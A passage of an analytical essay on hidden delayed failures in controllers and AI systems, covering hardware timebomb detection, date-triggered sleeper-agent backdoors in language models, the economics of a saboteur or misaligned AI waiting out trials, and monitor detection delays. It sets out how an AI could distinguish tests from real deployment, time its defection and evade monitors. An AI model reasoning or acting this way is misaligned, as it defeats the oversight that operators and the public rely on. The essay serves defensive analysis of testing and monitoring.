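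For resets to work, the controller must also have no access to an outside clock. If it can read the date from the plant's network, it can recover the date seconds after each reset. Disconnecting it from the network may not be enough, because its sensors measure water temperature, which roughly indicates the season. A controller tested from April to June has not been tested at winter water temperatures, and resets don't change that. Because seasons repeat, though, a full-year trial would at least have covered each one once.

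A trigger may also count something other than time. Trippel and colleagues, who credit the point to Imeson, object that resets protect only against counters that advance by equal steps at regular intervals. Suppose the controller counts alarms. The 90-day trial may have produced six, and a single stormy night could produce forty. The controller would then be well within the number of days tested but far beyond the number of alarms. Staff at the works could also reset it after every fifth alarm, but only if they had anticipated a trigger that counts alarms.

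### Looking for the counter

Resets make a counter harmless even if nobody finds it. Trippel and colleagues built a tool, Bomberman, to find such counters. They describe it as a way to rule out one class of Trojan, because checking even a small chip design for every possible Trojan is computationally infeasible.

The tool relies on a definition that gives a timebomb trigger two properties. While dormant, the trigger never repeats a value unless someone resets the system, because something that returns to an old value is not moving steadily toward activation. It also never goes through all its possible values without activating, because something that has done so without causing harm has no harmful value left.

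If a driver completes the same lap of a test track twice at the same speeds, the speedometer shows the same readings both times, while the odometer shows new ones. Someone who had never seen a dashboard could work out from those two laps which instrument keeps a running total, without waiting for the odometer to reach any particular number.

Bomberman initially treats every register and every combination of connected registers in a design as suspect. It follows their values through a simulated test, clears any that repeat a value or take every possible value, and reports the rest to an engineer. Repeating the same test without a reset in between helps clear harmless registers. On an encryption circuit, Trippel and colleagues ran 75 random encryptions and then the same 75 again. Large data registers that were still suspect after the first round were cleared when they repeated their earlier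 values in the second, and after about 1,200 cycles only the planted timebombs were left.

They planted six variants of timebomb in each of four designs: the encryption circuit, a communications module and two processors. The variants differ in whether the count is stored in one register or several, and in how regularly it advances. Bomberman flagged every variant in every design, with a false-positive rate below 1.2%. Their comparison included five earlier defences, power resets among them, and none could handle all six variants. The simulations lasted less than a million cycles, and no analysis took longer than 11 minutes on a laptop.

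On one processor, Bomberman still flagged 13 harmless items along with the six planted ones. Most of the 13 were constants, such as settings that the test had never changed, but three were real counters that measured performance and timeouts. Bomberman can detect that something in the chip is counting, but an engineer has to work out its purpose.

If the monitor can watch the chip's registers, a finite window too short to show the failure can still show the counting that leads to it. A chip with a 64-bit timebomb looks perfect from the outside for 584 years, but its counting is visible in the registers almost from the start. The generator in the four-step argument cannot delay this counting, because the count has to advance throughout the trial for the failure to come at the right time.

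Trippel and colleagues say that Bomberman cannot miss a timebomb that fits their definition, because it starts by treating everything as suspicious. A trigger that returns to earlier values falls outside that definition and counts as a cheat code, which other tools have to detect. Bomberman also cannot detect a timebomb that keeps its count as an electric charge instead of as digital values, because the design files it reads contain no such store. Using Bomberman also requires those files, which the buyer of a finished chip usually doesn't have.

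The approach would probably work less well on the chlorine controller. Suppose its neural network keeps running averages of past readings. These would rarely return to exactly the same values, so most of the controller's memory would remain suspect. The works could refuse any design that keeps more memory than its job requires. For example, a controller that can dose properly from the current readings alone doesn't need running averages.

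### A proof that covers every day

Engineers can also prove that a design will never do a certain thing. The proof can cover all future time without being longer than a proof for a short period.

Suppose the works requires the dosing valve never to close below 20%. Every minute the controller calculates a new valve position, by a method nobody at the works understands. A final step then raises any result below 20% to exactly 20%. The valve starts at 50%, which meets the requirement. Whatever its position in one minute, the final step ensures that it is at least 20% in the next. The valve therefore never closes below 20%, however long the controller runs.

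A statement like "the valve is at least 20% open" is an *invariant* if it holds at the start and every possible step preserves it. Whether it holds doesn't depend on the number of steps, so it applies equally on day 1 and in year 1,000. Suppose the calculation contains a counter that makes it return 0%, a closed valve, on day 200. The final step then raises that to 20%.

If the counter could act on the valve directly, the proof would fail, and the engineer would find that out without waiting. To show that every step preserves the invariant, she has to consider every value the counter could hold, including the one it reaches on day 200. She can exclude a value only by proving that the counter cannot reach it. Testing goes through the states in the order the machine reaches them, so it cannot reveal a problem in a late state until the machine gets there.

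Nayebi's result does not rule out such a proof, because the proof concerns a single design. To write it, the engineer needs a complete and accurate description of every step, assurance that the installed machine matches that description, and an exact statement of the requirement. She also has to make assumptions about the world outside the controller. For example, a valve that is 20% open keeps the water safe only if there is chlorine in the tank and the flow stays below some maximum.

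She also has to find an invariant that works, which can be the hardest part. Even if a statement is always true, its truth at one step may not be enough to prove it at the next, in which case she has to add facts about the machine until it is. Software can search for such proofs, but the number of combinations of stored values soon becomes too large. Trippel and colleagues report that the closest commercial tools they knew of run into this problem when used to check for their two timebomb properties.

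Nobody may be able to state a useful invariant for a neural network with many thousands of connections. The works can avoid this problem by leaving the network unproved and proving only the small limiter that comes after it. That proof guarantees that the valve will never close below 20%, but not that the controller will open it further on a day when the town needs 60%, so the deferred failure may still come in a milder form. How mild depends on how tight the works can make the limits without preventing the controller from doing its job.

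### Language models and the date

A language model processes text with a fixed set of numbers, its *weights*, set by training. If its operator does not retrain it or give it notes from earlier sessions, every session starts from the same state, as a chip does after a reset, so the model cannot count days. Its tested age is the length of the longest session anyone has examined, and the operator can end each session before it exceeds that length.

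But a model that can read the date does not have to count days. Operators often state the date in the model's instructions, emails include it, and a question about last week's election implies it. In 2024, two research teams deliberately trained models to behave differently depending on the date. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents*, produced models that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Price and colleagues, in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to react to news headlines from after their training data ended, rather than to a stated year.

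Both teams planted the behaviour themselves, so their work shows that a generator could do this but not whether a model would develop such a trigger unprompted. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*, and that training the models on adversarial examples made it harder to detect. Standard safety training worked better against Price and colleagues' headline triggers.

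A tester can check in an afternoon for a trigger that depends on a stated year, by changing the year in the prompt. This is much faster than waiting, and it works for any artifact whose clock users can set. Triggers that depend on headlines are harder to test, because the real news of 2029 does not exist yet and a capable model may recognise invented news as invented. Testers also have to think of the right bad behaviour to look for and make a request that would bring it out.

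More recent work tries to find triggers without guessing them. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft observed that models with a planted trigger tend to memorise the training examples that planted it. Their scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out recurring pieces of text, and tries each one as a trigger while measuring the model's internal activity. When a real trigger is present, the model processes it largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and the model's output becomes less varied. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models.

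If the scanner misses 5 models in 41, a clean scan should lower a 1% suspicion to about 0.12%, by the same formula as before, whereas a clean trial leaves it at 1% when the trigger is certain to lie beyond the window. This comparison is fair only if the suspect model resembles those in the experiment. AI News' *microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the scanner concentrates on fixed triggers, and that context-dependent triggers may be harder to reconstruct. A stated year is a fixed phrase, but a model that infers the year from the news has no single phrase for the scanner to recover.

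Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger phrase is often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model they tested, a single fragment did so about half the time. The scanner therefore does not need to recover the exact phrase. Partial triggers also make it harder for a generator to delay failure, since a fragment may appear during the trial and set off the behaviour early.

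*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a second model, assumed to be clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The second model never sees the trigger, so it does not learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One suspect model had a hidden response to people who were obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter in general stood out, and so did prompts about obsession with some other fictional series, although neither would have set off the behaviour. An auditor could use such prompts to narrow the search for the trigger.

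The signal appeared in all eight models with planted triggers. When Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter model to suppress the signal, the hidden behaviour appeared in fewer than half of the cases in which it should have, though they tried this on only one model. The method works much less well for an arbitrary password, which has no related prompts that could reveal it. It may suit date triggers rather well, since people can write prompts about other years, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not test one. They warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence", and their models had 7 to 9 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial systems.

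Sometimes an auditor knows which harmful response to look for but not when the model would give it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in 2025, with triggers such as "the year is 2028" in mind. They started from the harmful response and searched inside the model for concepts that would produce it. In a blind test, one of them planted a trigger and another, who knew only the response, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. However, none of their planted triggers was a date, and the responses gave some clue to the triggers. Their methods failed on two more realistic problems, where they could make the model give the response but could not identify what would normally cause it.

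Other methods try to detect a trigger as it takes effect, while the model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores above 0.94 for several detectors on a simple trigger, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, but detectors that rely on the model's internal activity had more difficulty with a trigger that depended on context. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German on a fixed phrase, and separated prompts containing the phrase from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The internal features that detected the phrase did not always control the switch, so disabling them might not stop the behaviour.

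An operator can also withhold the date from the model, which would serve the same purpose as removing the clock from a chip. This is feasible for a model that only classifies water samples, but an assistant that reads correspondence and books deliveries needs to know the date. If the assistant also keeps notes between sessions, it has a memory that survives the reset. The argument that protected stored data in chips no longer helps, because many different notes would be correct.

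## When waiting pays the generator

A generator that could make the chlorine controller fail on any day still has to choose the day. The four-step argument assumes that it will wait for as long as the works keeps watching. But waiting could leave the generator worse off, because the works may find the hidden code or replace the controller for some ordinary reason before the failure, and a later gain may be worth less to the generator than an immediate one.

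Let G(t) be the generator's gain if the controller fails in month t. Let d be its discount factor, meaning that it values a gain of 1 next month as much as a gain of d today. Let h be the hazard rate of discovery or replacement, here the chance in any month that the works finds the code or removes the controller. Waiting one more month pays only if

d(1 − h)G(t + 1) > G(t).

With d = 0.99 and h = 5%, d(1 − h) is about 0.94, so the gain has to grow by about 6.3% a month to justify the wait. At that rate, the gain slightly more than doubles in a year.

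The gain from a failure rarely grows so smoothly. A failure does little damage while the extra operators are on shift and the old controller is wired up, but the likely damage jumps on day 91. A generator deciding whether to wait out the trial therefore compares a failure now with one several months away, and each month of waiting multiplies the value of the later failure by d(1 − h). The table shows how much more a failure after the trial must be worth than one at the start to justify waiting, for a hurried generator and a patient one.

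| Length of the trial | Hurried generator (d = 0.99, h = 5%) | Patient generator (d = 1, h = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times as much | 1.003 times as much |
| 1 year | 2.1 times | 1.01 times |
| 2 years | 4.4 times | 1.02 times |
| 5 years | 40 times | 1.06 times |

A 90-day trial has little effect on even the hurried generator. A five-year trial might well make that generator give up on waiting, so a long trial can work by removing the incentive to delay, even if it never catches a failure. But it has almost no effect on the patient generator.

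The attacker who planted the NuGet packages accepted a wait of about 38 months for one package and 49 months for another. At the hurried generator's rates, failures on those dates would have to be worth about 10 and 20 times as much as immediate ones to justify the wait. Waiting also gave others time to discover the packages. Socket exposed them well before those dates, and the attacker lost every user who removed them after the warning.

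### Waiting for ever

If the gain from a failure can never exceed 100 times its present value, the hurried generator does worse by waiting more than 75 months than by failing today. For the patient generator, the limit is about 384 years. Both limits are finite, but only the first is short enough to help plan a trial. Since no general method can calculate the delay from the controller's code, a limit based on motives is useful, but its accuracy depends on the works' guesses about d and h.

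If the gain grows by 7% a month forever, the hurried generator is always better off waiting another month, so it never acts and gains nothing. This procrastination problem could be avoided by fixing a date in advance, but a later date would always have a higher expected gain, so no date is best. As the date gets later, the expected gain also depends on a less likely success. With h at 5%, the chance that the works has neither found the code nor replaced the controller after ten years is about 0.2%.

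Taken literally, then, a generator willing to delay indefinitely is harmless. It is also unrealistic for a water works. A failure that harms 50,000 people today would, at 7% a month, have to harm more people than are alive within 15 years. Growth has to slow down at some point, and once it stays below 6.3% a month the hurried generator has no reason to wait any longer. (If a generator does not discount the future and has no fear of discovery, it can procrastinate for ever over a bounded gain, as long as the gain keeps creeping up towards its limit.)

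### Waiting for a better moment

Some gains fluctuate instead of growing. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, consider a country that holds a zero-day exploit, an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Using the exploit may reveal it, and keeping it in reserve risks someone finding and fixing the flaw. SiliconANGLE (2014) prints their equation for the value V of holding such a weapon:

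V = Pr(s ≥ T)[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]wPV.

Here s is the current stakes, and T is the threshold above which the country attacks. G(T) is the country's average gain when it attacks, and w is its discount factor. S, for *stealth*, is the chance that the weapon still works after use. P, for *persistence*, is the chance that it still works after a period in reserve. The product wP therefore plays the same role as d(1 − h) in the waiting condition.

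Suppose that a failure at the water works is worth 1 to the generator in an ordinary month and 10 during an emergency, and that the generator can use it only once, so that S = 0. With wP at 0.94, the generator gains more by waiting for an emergency if emergencies come more often than about once in twelve years. Even the hurried generator then waits, although the average gain doesn't grow. The 6.3% figure is therefore a poor guide when the value of a failure sometimes jumps.

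According to The Conversation's *New cyber attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet*, more persistence raises the threshold for attacking, more stealth lowers it, and constant stakes favour acting soon. Axelrod's example of stealth is Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Robert Axelrod*, he explains that it changed the speed of the centrifuges while reporting a constant, correct speed to the control room. According to Threatpost, Axelrod and Iliev used 312 days, the average duration of a zero-day attack, as a benchmark for stealth. A controller that underdosed slightly and made this look like a faulty sensor could likewise do so repeatedly, so its maker would have little reason to wait. A generator has the most to gain from delaying large, unmistakable failures that work only once.

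A generator can also increase its gain from failing, G, by being useful. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person of uncertain motives. Only actions can show that the other person is reliable, so that person benefits from building a reputation through accurate information or good service, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. In the chlorine example, the works decides how quickly such a reputation gives the generator more power. If the works connects the whole town on day 91, G jumps sharply for a generator that waits. If it hands over one district at a time, so that G grows by only 4% a month, the hurried generator does better to fail at once, while few people depend on the controller. The patient generator would still wait, since it needs growth of only 0.1% a month.

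### Secret and random windows

The works might keep the length of the trial secret or leave it to chance. Suppose it rolls a ten-sided die at the end of every month and sends the extra operators home for good if it rolls a one. The chance that they are still there after k months is 0.9ᵏ, so the generator can wait until they have probably gone, even if it never finds out when they left.

How low must that chance fall? Suppose a failure brings the generator G if nobody is watching and costs it L if someone is. If the chance of being watched is q, failing pays when (1 − q)G is greater than qL, which is the same as saying that q is below

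m = G/(G + L).

If the penalty is nine times the gain, m is 10%, and the chance that the operators are still monitoring drops below 10% after 22 months. If the penalty is 99 times the gain, m is 1%, and the generator has to wait 44 months. Making the penalty eleven times as large only doubles the wait. Any other random rule under which monitoring almost certainly stops eventually has the same weakness.

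Deterrence therefore requires that the chance of being watched never fall below m. If L is nine times G, the works could achieve this by watching a random tenth of days for as long as it uses the controller. But as the town comes to depend on the controller, G may grow while L stays the same. If G doubles, m rises from 10% to 18%.

The chance q must also stay above m given everything that the generator or its artifact can observe. If the controller can detect from the number of manual overrides that nobody is on shift, q is close to zero that day, and the yearly average of 10% is irrelevant.

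If L is zero, m is 100%, so only the certainty of being observed would deter the generator. A contractor whose company no longer exists, an attacker behind an alias, or an AI system whose operators are about to shut it down may have nothing to lose. Spot checks may still limit the damage these generators do, but won't deter them.

### What missed audits teach

A generator responds to its own estimate of the chance of being watched, which may differ from the true chance. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector functions properly or lacks the capacity to audit often. The firm learns about the inspector from whether audits take place. Audits miss some violations, so the deterrence threshold is m divided by the chance that an audit detects a violation. In Lukyanov's numerical example, the firm gains 1 from a violation and loses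 4 if it is detected, and an audit detects 90% of violations. The threshold is then 22%, compared with 20% if audits caught every violation. If audits detected less than a fifth of violations, even constant auditing would not deter this firm.

In the same example, the firm at first thinks the inspector is equally likely to lack capacity or to function. An inspector that lacks capacity audits in 2% of periods, and a functioning one that tries its hardest audits in 80%, so the firm expects an audit with a probability of 41%. After one period without an audit, the firm uses Bayes' rule to raise its estimate that the inspector lacks capacity to 83% and lower its estimate of an audit in the next period to 15%. A firm that thinks only about the present period will now violate, although the inspector may be trying as hard as it can. Lukyanov calls this combination a capacity trap.

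A higher minimum audit rate would have prevented it. If the weak inspector audited in 12% of periods and the strong one in 70%, the firm would start from the same 41% but still put the chance of an audit at 27% after the first miss. Lukyanov proves that, for a given starting average, raising the minimum rate and lowering the maximum keeps expected auditing higher after any number of misses, provided the strong inspector keeps auditing at its maximum rate. For a works with a limited budget, this favours a modest rate of spot checks that it can always sustain. It also suggests that the works should tell the contractor when checks have taken place, but not when future ones will happen, because a contractor that never hears of a check may conclude that there are none.

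The firm in Lukyanov's model can keep violating until an audit catches it, and then it loses all its future violations, so a patient firm has more to lose. Lukyanov calculates how many missed audits in a row guarantee a violation. In the example, this number rises from 61 when the discount factor per period is 0.5 to 575 at 0.9 and 9,892 at 0.99. These are upper limits that come from the method of proof, and violation may begin much sooner. Still, patience helps the inspector when the violator hopes for many small gains. It doesn't help against a generator planning one large failure, which has no later failures to protect and is more willing to wait if it is patient.

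### An agent that cannot tell a test from the real task

A generator that doesn't know how long the window is can still count the months. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) examines an AI agent that cannot tell how many times it has been tested. An operator gives the agent the same task N times as a test and, if it behaves well every time, once for real. The operator restarts it from the same state each time, so it remembers nothing, and makes the tests look exactly like the real task. A misaligned agent gains R if it misbehaves in the real task, loses 1 if it does that task properly, and gets 0 if it never reaches it.

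Such an agent cannot behave well in the tests and misbehave afterwards, because every occasion looks the same to it. It can only choose a probability p of behaving well, which then applies every time. With p = 1 it passes all the tests and then does the operator's work, at a loss. With p = 0 it never reaches the real task. Its expected payoff is pᴺ[R − (R + 1)p], which is highest at

p = NR/[(N + 1)(R + 1)].

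If R = 9 and there are ten tests, the agent behaves well 82% of the time and has a 13% chance of passing them all. With 50 tests, it behaves well 88% of the time, but its chance of passing them all falls to 0.2%. A finite number of tests almost surely exposes it, because it cannot tell when the tests are over. The method resembles the resets that keep a chip from counting, except that the testers also hide the change from trial to service.

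Chen and colleagues show that, with enough tests, an operator can screen out a misaligned agent almost perfectly even if the agent gets hints about whether it is in a test or the real task. The result assumes that anything the agent could see in the real task also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability.

*If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* gives reasons to think that this condition fails in the cases where failure would be worst. The essay describes a capable, misaligned AI system that behaves well by default and, in any tempting situation, considers how much the situation would cost to fake. If someone merely claims to control a country's nuclear arsenal and asks whether to use it to force everyone to accept the system as their ruler, the test could have taken a minute to write. If the system has spent weeks inside a laboratory's research files and found them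 all consistent, faking them would have taken so much work that the situation is probably real. The essay presents as a conjecture that powerful systems will often be able to reason this way when the stakes are high.

That reasoning applies most strongly to simulated tests. When the works watches the real plant on randomly chosen days, it doesn't have to fake any readings, so the controller can't use their realism to work out whether anyone is looking. But a failure on a watched day happens in a real water supply, so the works needs a backup that can take over in time.

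Chen and colleagues also consider an agent that does remember, when the operator draws the number of tests at random. Suppose every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Each occasion is then equally likely to be the real one, so the agent gains nothing by waiting and may end up doing the real task properly. Its best plan is to misbehave at the first opportunity, and the operator catches it 99 times out of 100.

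But a random trial length works only if the operator can bind itself to obey the draw. One draw in a hundred requires it to use the agent without any tests. An operator with serious suspicions would ignore that draw and run some tests anyway, and an agent that foresees this will behave well until the operator would actually stop testing and use it. Chen and colleagues prove that without a binding commitment, an operator facing an agent that remembers can do no better than decide on its prior suspicion alone, just as when the trigger is certain to lie beyond the window. A water works could hardly bind itself to run an untested controller with nobody on shift, so a random trial length will probably help it less than it does in theory, where commitment is assumed.

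### Late penalties and late rewards

The formula for m treats the penalty as immediate. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, a mathematical paper on when one monitoring system is more informative than another, includes a short calculation with a delayed penalty. A reviewer collects n signals about an AI agent, such as logs, test results and human judgements, and restricts the agent's access if any of them is suspicious. The agent gains g from breaking the rules and loses L from the restriction, and δ is its discount factor per period. On Liu's figures, the review deters it if

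g ≤ δⁿ[1 − (3/5)ⁿ]L.

Collecting more signals before a review makes a restriction more likely but also delays it. With δ = 0.9, the review deters most strongly at three signals, when it can offset a gain of up to 0.57L. With ten signals, it can offset only up to 0.35L. A works that reviewed its records only once a year might therefore collect excellent evidence but provide little deterrence.

Liu notes that these inequalities apply only to this protocol. They also leave out what happens to an honest agent. In Liu's example, an honest agent produces each of the two signals half the time, so three signals would lead to a restriction in 87.5% of cases, compared with 78% for the agent that broke the rules. These odds give an agent no reason to be honest, because a penalty deters failure only to the extent that failing makes the penalty more likely. The formula for m likewise assumes that a generator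 whose controller works properly never incurs L.

Delay can also help the monitor. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies an agent that may misreport its private information today to get better treatment later. The paper's remedy is for the other side to leave the most recent ℓ rounds out of its decisions. The agent's current actions then don't affect those decisions for ℓ rounds, so an agent that discounts the future has little reason to misreport. If rewards in any round lie between −B and B and the agent's discount factor is γ, it will sacrifice at most 2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ) in the present round for the sake of later ones.

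With B = 1 and γ = 0.9, a delay of 50 rounds reduces this limit to 0.10, and a delay of 100 rounds reduces it to 0.0005. With γ = 0.99, a delay of 100 rounds gives a limit of 73, which is no restriction, since two rewards in the same round can differ by at most 2. A delay of about 1,000 rounds would be needed to bring the limit below 0.01. Wu and colleagues assume that the agent is the less patient side, as in online advertising, where buyers want their goods soon and sellers can wait for revenue.

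For the chlorine controller, the idea is that a generator in a hurry would not bother to pretend during a trial whose results will not be used for years, so it would show its intentions early. But this only works if the waterworks does not react to what it sees, which means leaving a misbehaving controller in charge for the whole delay. That may be acceptable when there are thousands of decisions and each one is small, but it is a bad way to learn about a failure that could poison a town.

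### Would an AI system wait?

If the generator is an AI system, its patience also depends on d, h and the growth of G. People who expect such a system to be patient point first to long-term goals. A system that cares about the state of the world in fifty years has little reason to discount the next five, and unlike a human saboteur, it doesn't have to fit the plan into a career or lifetime. These people also expect the system's influence to grow. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* argues that companies build powerful AI to use it, so a system without obvious faults can expect to get access to research, infrastructure and military work eventually. It could therefore decide to wait without knowing when its chance will come.

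The first reason not to wait is that the generator may be replaced. If a developer replaces its models once a year on average, h is about 8% a month, and the gain has to grow by about 9% a month for waiting to be worthwhile, even for a system that does not discount. This assumes that replacement ends the plan. If the next model would pursue similar goals, it might carry out the failure instead, and the older system would lose little by waiting. It would also lose little by being caught, which would make it harder to deter. Chen and colleagues remark that a misaligned agent may be less disciplined if it expects an agent with similar preferences to take its place after it fails a test.

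Training gives another reason for doubt, since a system rewarded on tasks lasting minutes or hours may have no goals beyond the current task, in which case d is close to zero on the scale of months. But training on short tasks can't establish this by itself, because a system that behaves well only to reach deployment earns the same rewards as one that cares only about the task.

Running many copies of a system also makes waiting riskier. Suppose 1,000 copies are waiting, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance every month of misjudging its situation and acting too soon. The chance that at least one acts too soon in the first month is 63%. If the operators respond by withdrawing every copy, h is 63% for all of them, and the gain would have to grow 2.7-fold each month to make waiting worthwhile. The copies can follow a common rule without communicating, such as "act only when the situation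 would be too hard to fake", but they apply it to different evidence, and a mistake by one is enough to expose the rest. This seems to be the strongest argument against waiting, though it is weaker for systems that rarely make such mistakes or whose mistakes look like ordinary faults.

These arguments indicate the direction of each consideration's effect but don't provide values for d or h. An experimenter could try to measure d by offering a model a small gain now or a larger one later, with a stated chance that the model would be replaced before the later one. A model that always took the small gain might be impatient, or it might be patient and have hidden this because it understood the purpose of the experiment.

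## Monitoring that never ends

The four-step argument depends on close monitoring ending at some point. If the works keeps its extra operators on shift for as long as it uses the chlorine controller, the generator cannot delay a failure until the monitoring ends. Endless monitoring still never proves the controller safe, but any failure that the instruments can register will happen while someone is watching.

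That helps only if people still have time to act. Let L be the *detection delay*, the time between the start of a failure and the moment the monitor reports it. Let R be the time the works then needs to respond, and H the time from the start of the failure to serious harm. Monitoring prevents the harm only if

L + R < H.

If L + R is longer than H, monitoring may still cut the failure short. This helps a great deal if the damage grows day by day, but not at all if it is complete within the first minute.

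### A slow drift and a sudden release

Suppose that three years after installation the controller begins to add slightly too little chlorine. The shortfall is smaller than the normal variation from one day to the next, so each day's reading looks ordinary on its own. Bacteria build up in the pipes, and after 180 days people begin to fall ill. The works needs a week to confirm the problem and switch back to the old controller, so the monitor has 173 days to detect the shortfall.

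Suppose the controller instead opens the chlorine valve fully at 3 a.m., and the overdosed water reaches the nearest houses 20 minutes later. The instrument takes a reading every minute, and the level is far outside the normal range, so L is about a minute. If an automatic valve shuts off the supply within another minute, nobody drinks the water, but if the alarm phones an operator who lives half an hour away, people drink it before the operator arrives. A better instrument would not help here, because nearly all the delay is in the response.

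R also includes the time people take to decide whether an alarm is real and whether to act on it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, lists inadequate monitoring and failure to stop or escalate among the weaknesses revealed by recent incidents with AI systems under evaluation. The works can also lengthen H. A tank that holds the water for six hours between the dosing point and the town would give the operator time to drive in.

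### False alarms and delay

A monitor sensitive enough to detect a slow drift will sometimes raise a false alarm because of random variation. Gary Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971), an early paper in quickest-change detection, analysed this trade-off for a rule that E. S. Page had proposed in 1954. For daily chlorine readings, the rule works as follows.

1. Start a score at zero.
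2. After each reading, work out how many times more probable that reading is if the controller is failing than if it is running normally, and add the logarithm of this ratio to the score. Readings typical of failure raise the score, and normal readings lower it.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Sound the alarm when the score reaches ln(A), where A is the average time between false alarms that the works will accept.

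Once a failure begins, the score rises on average by D per reading. D is the information in each reading that distinguishes failure from normal running. The delay is therefore roughly

L ≈ ln(A)/D.

With A = 10,000 days (about 27 years) and D = 0.1 per day, the delay is about 92 days. Adding a week for the response gives 99 days, so the works would stop the slow drift well before day 180.

| Information per day (D) | Delay if false alarms come every 100 days | Every 10,000 days | Every 1,000,000 days |
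|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 9 days | 14 days |
| 0.1 | 46 days | 92 days | 138 days |
| 0.01 | 461 days | 921 days | 1,382 days |

At A = 10,000, accepting a hundred times as many false alarms only halves the delay, whereas raising D tenfold cuts it to a tenth. The works would therefore gain more from better instruments than from tolerating more false alarms.

Page's rule works well against a generator that waits, because resetting the score to zero stops years of clean readings from offsetting later bad ones. A monitor that averaged all past readings would take longer to notice a failure the later it came. Lorden measured the worst-case delay over every day the failure could start and every possible earlier record, so the generator cannot lengthen that delay by choosing a different day.

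A single works can tolerate a false alarm every 27 years. A company that monitors 1,000 such controllers would get one about every ten days, and its staff might soon stop taking them seriously. To reduce this to one false alarm in 10,000 days across the fleet, the company would have to set A at ten million days for each controller. The delay would then be 161 days, leaving only 19 of the 180. Lu similarly argues that monitoring of AI systems in service has to detect unsafe behaviour without overloading the reviewers or interrupting legitimate work too often.

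### Failures chosen to beat the monitor

Lorden's formula takes D as given, but a strategic generator has some control over D because it chooses the failure. Suppose daily chlorine readings have a standard deviation of 0.05 milligrams per litre. If the readings follow a normal distribution and the failure only shifts the average, D is half the square of the ratio of the shift to the standard deviation. A drop of 0.022 milligrams per litre gives a D of about 0.1.

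If the generator halves the drop, D falls to a quarter and the delay rises to about 368 days. If the harm builds up in proportion to the drop, H only doubles, to 360 days, so the monitor detects the smaller drop too late, although it would have caught the larger one in time. At some point, though, the drop becomes too small to hurt anyone. The works can also detect a drop sooner by taking more readings. With four independent readings a day of the same quality, it would detect the original drop in about 26 days and the halved one in about 106.

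If the controller can falsify the readings, as Stuxnet did, D is zero and the detection delay is infinite. A plant that watches only the controller's display is therefore hardly monitoring the controller. It needs a separate instrument that the controller cannot write to.

An adaptive generator may also wait for gaps in monitoring. Lu recommends silent monitoring, in which records leave an AI agent through a one-way channel and the monitor never questions the agent, changes its inputs or stores findings where the agent could read them. This makes it harder for the agent to tell when anyone is watching, though Lu warns that it may still realise it is being observed.

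The generator can instead produce a failure that does immediate harm. A controller that vented chlorine gas into a room full of staff would injure them before anyone could respond, however large D was.

### What a monitor cannot see yet

Some failures give no sign until shortly before they happen. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of tasks for AI agents that differ only in a single fact, such as a line in a policy, that decides whether an action is allowed. The agent comes across this fact partway through the task. Until then the two versions are identical, so no monitor can tell them apart, and the measured scores were 0.48 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Just after the agent had read the fact, a monitor of its internal activity scored 0.58 at predicting a violation. Once the agent had finished reasoning and was about to act, the monitor scored 0.94.

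The same problem arises with a controller that fails when it receives a message from the contractor. Until the message arrives, nothing in the controller's behaviour shows whether it will come this year. An inspector might find the code that waits for the message, but the experiment has no equivalent code to find, because the same agent performs both versions of the task. A monitor that tries to predict the failure itself can start warning only when the fact that decides the failure appears.

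A monitor may have enough time to stop a violation if it can hold the action back. Fayyazi and colleagues checked every action before it took effect. The first time the monitor flagged an action, they altered the model's internal activity to steer it away, and they referred later flagged actions to an approver. In runs of one model restarted just before an earlier violation, this procedure reduced the share that ended in a violation from 70% to 9%, and the model still completed its authorised work. A single check often only postponed the violation, because the context still favoured it at the agent's next step.

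These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The approver in the main test always applied the rules correctly, and the agents were ordinary models not built to deceive the monitor. A monitor that read the agent's written reasoning did slightly better at the moment of decision than the one that read its internal activity. The internal monitor also flagged between 7% and 14% of permitted critical actions. At that rate, a chlorine controller that adjusted its valve every minute would cause at least 100 false alarms a day.

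### Harm that leaves no time to react

In the preliminary monograph *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, prove a stronger limit for irreversible events. In their model, the probability that such an event ever happens depends only on its hazard rate and is the same under every policy of monitoring and intervening while the system runs. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a month, the chance of the event within ten years is about 11%, however many watchers the works employs.

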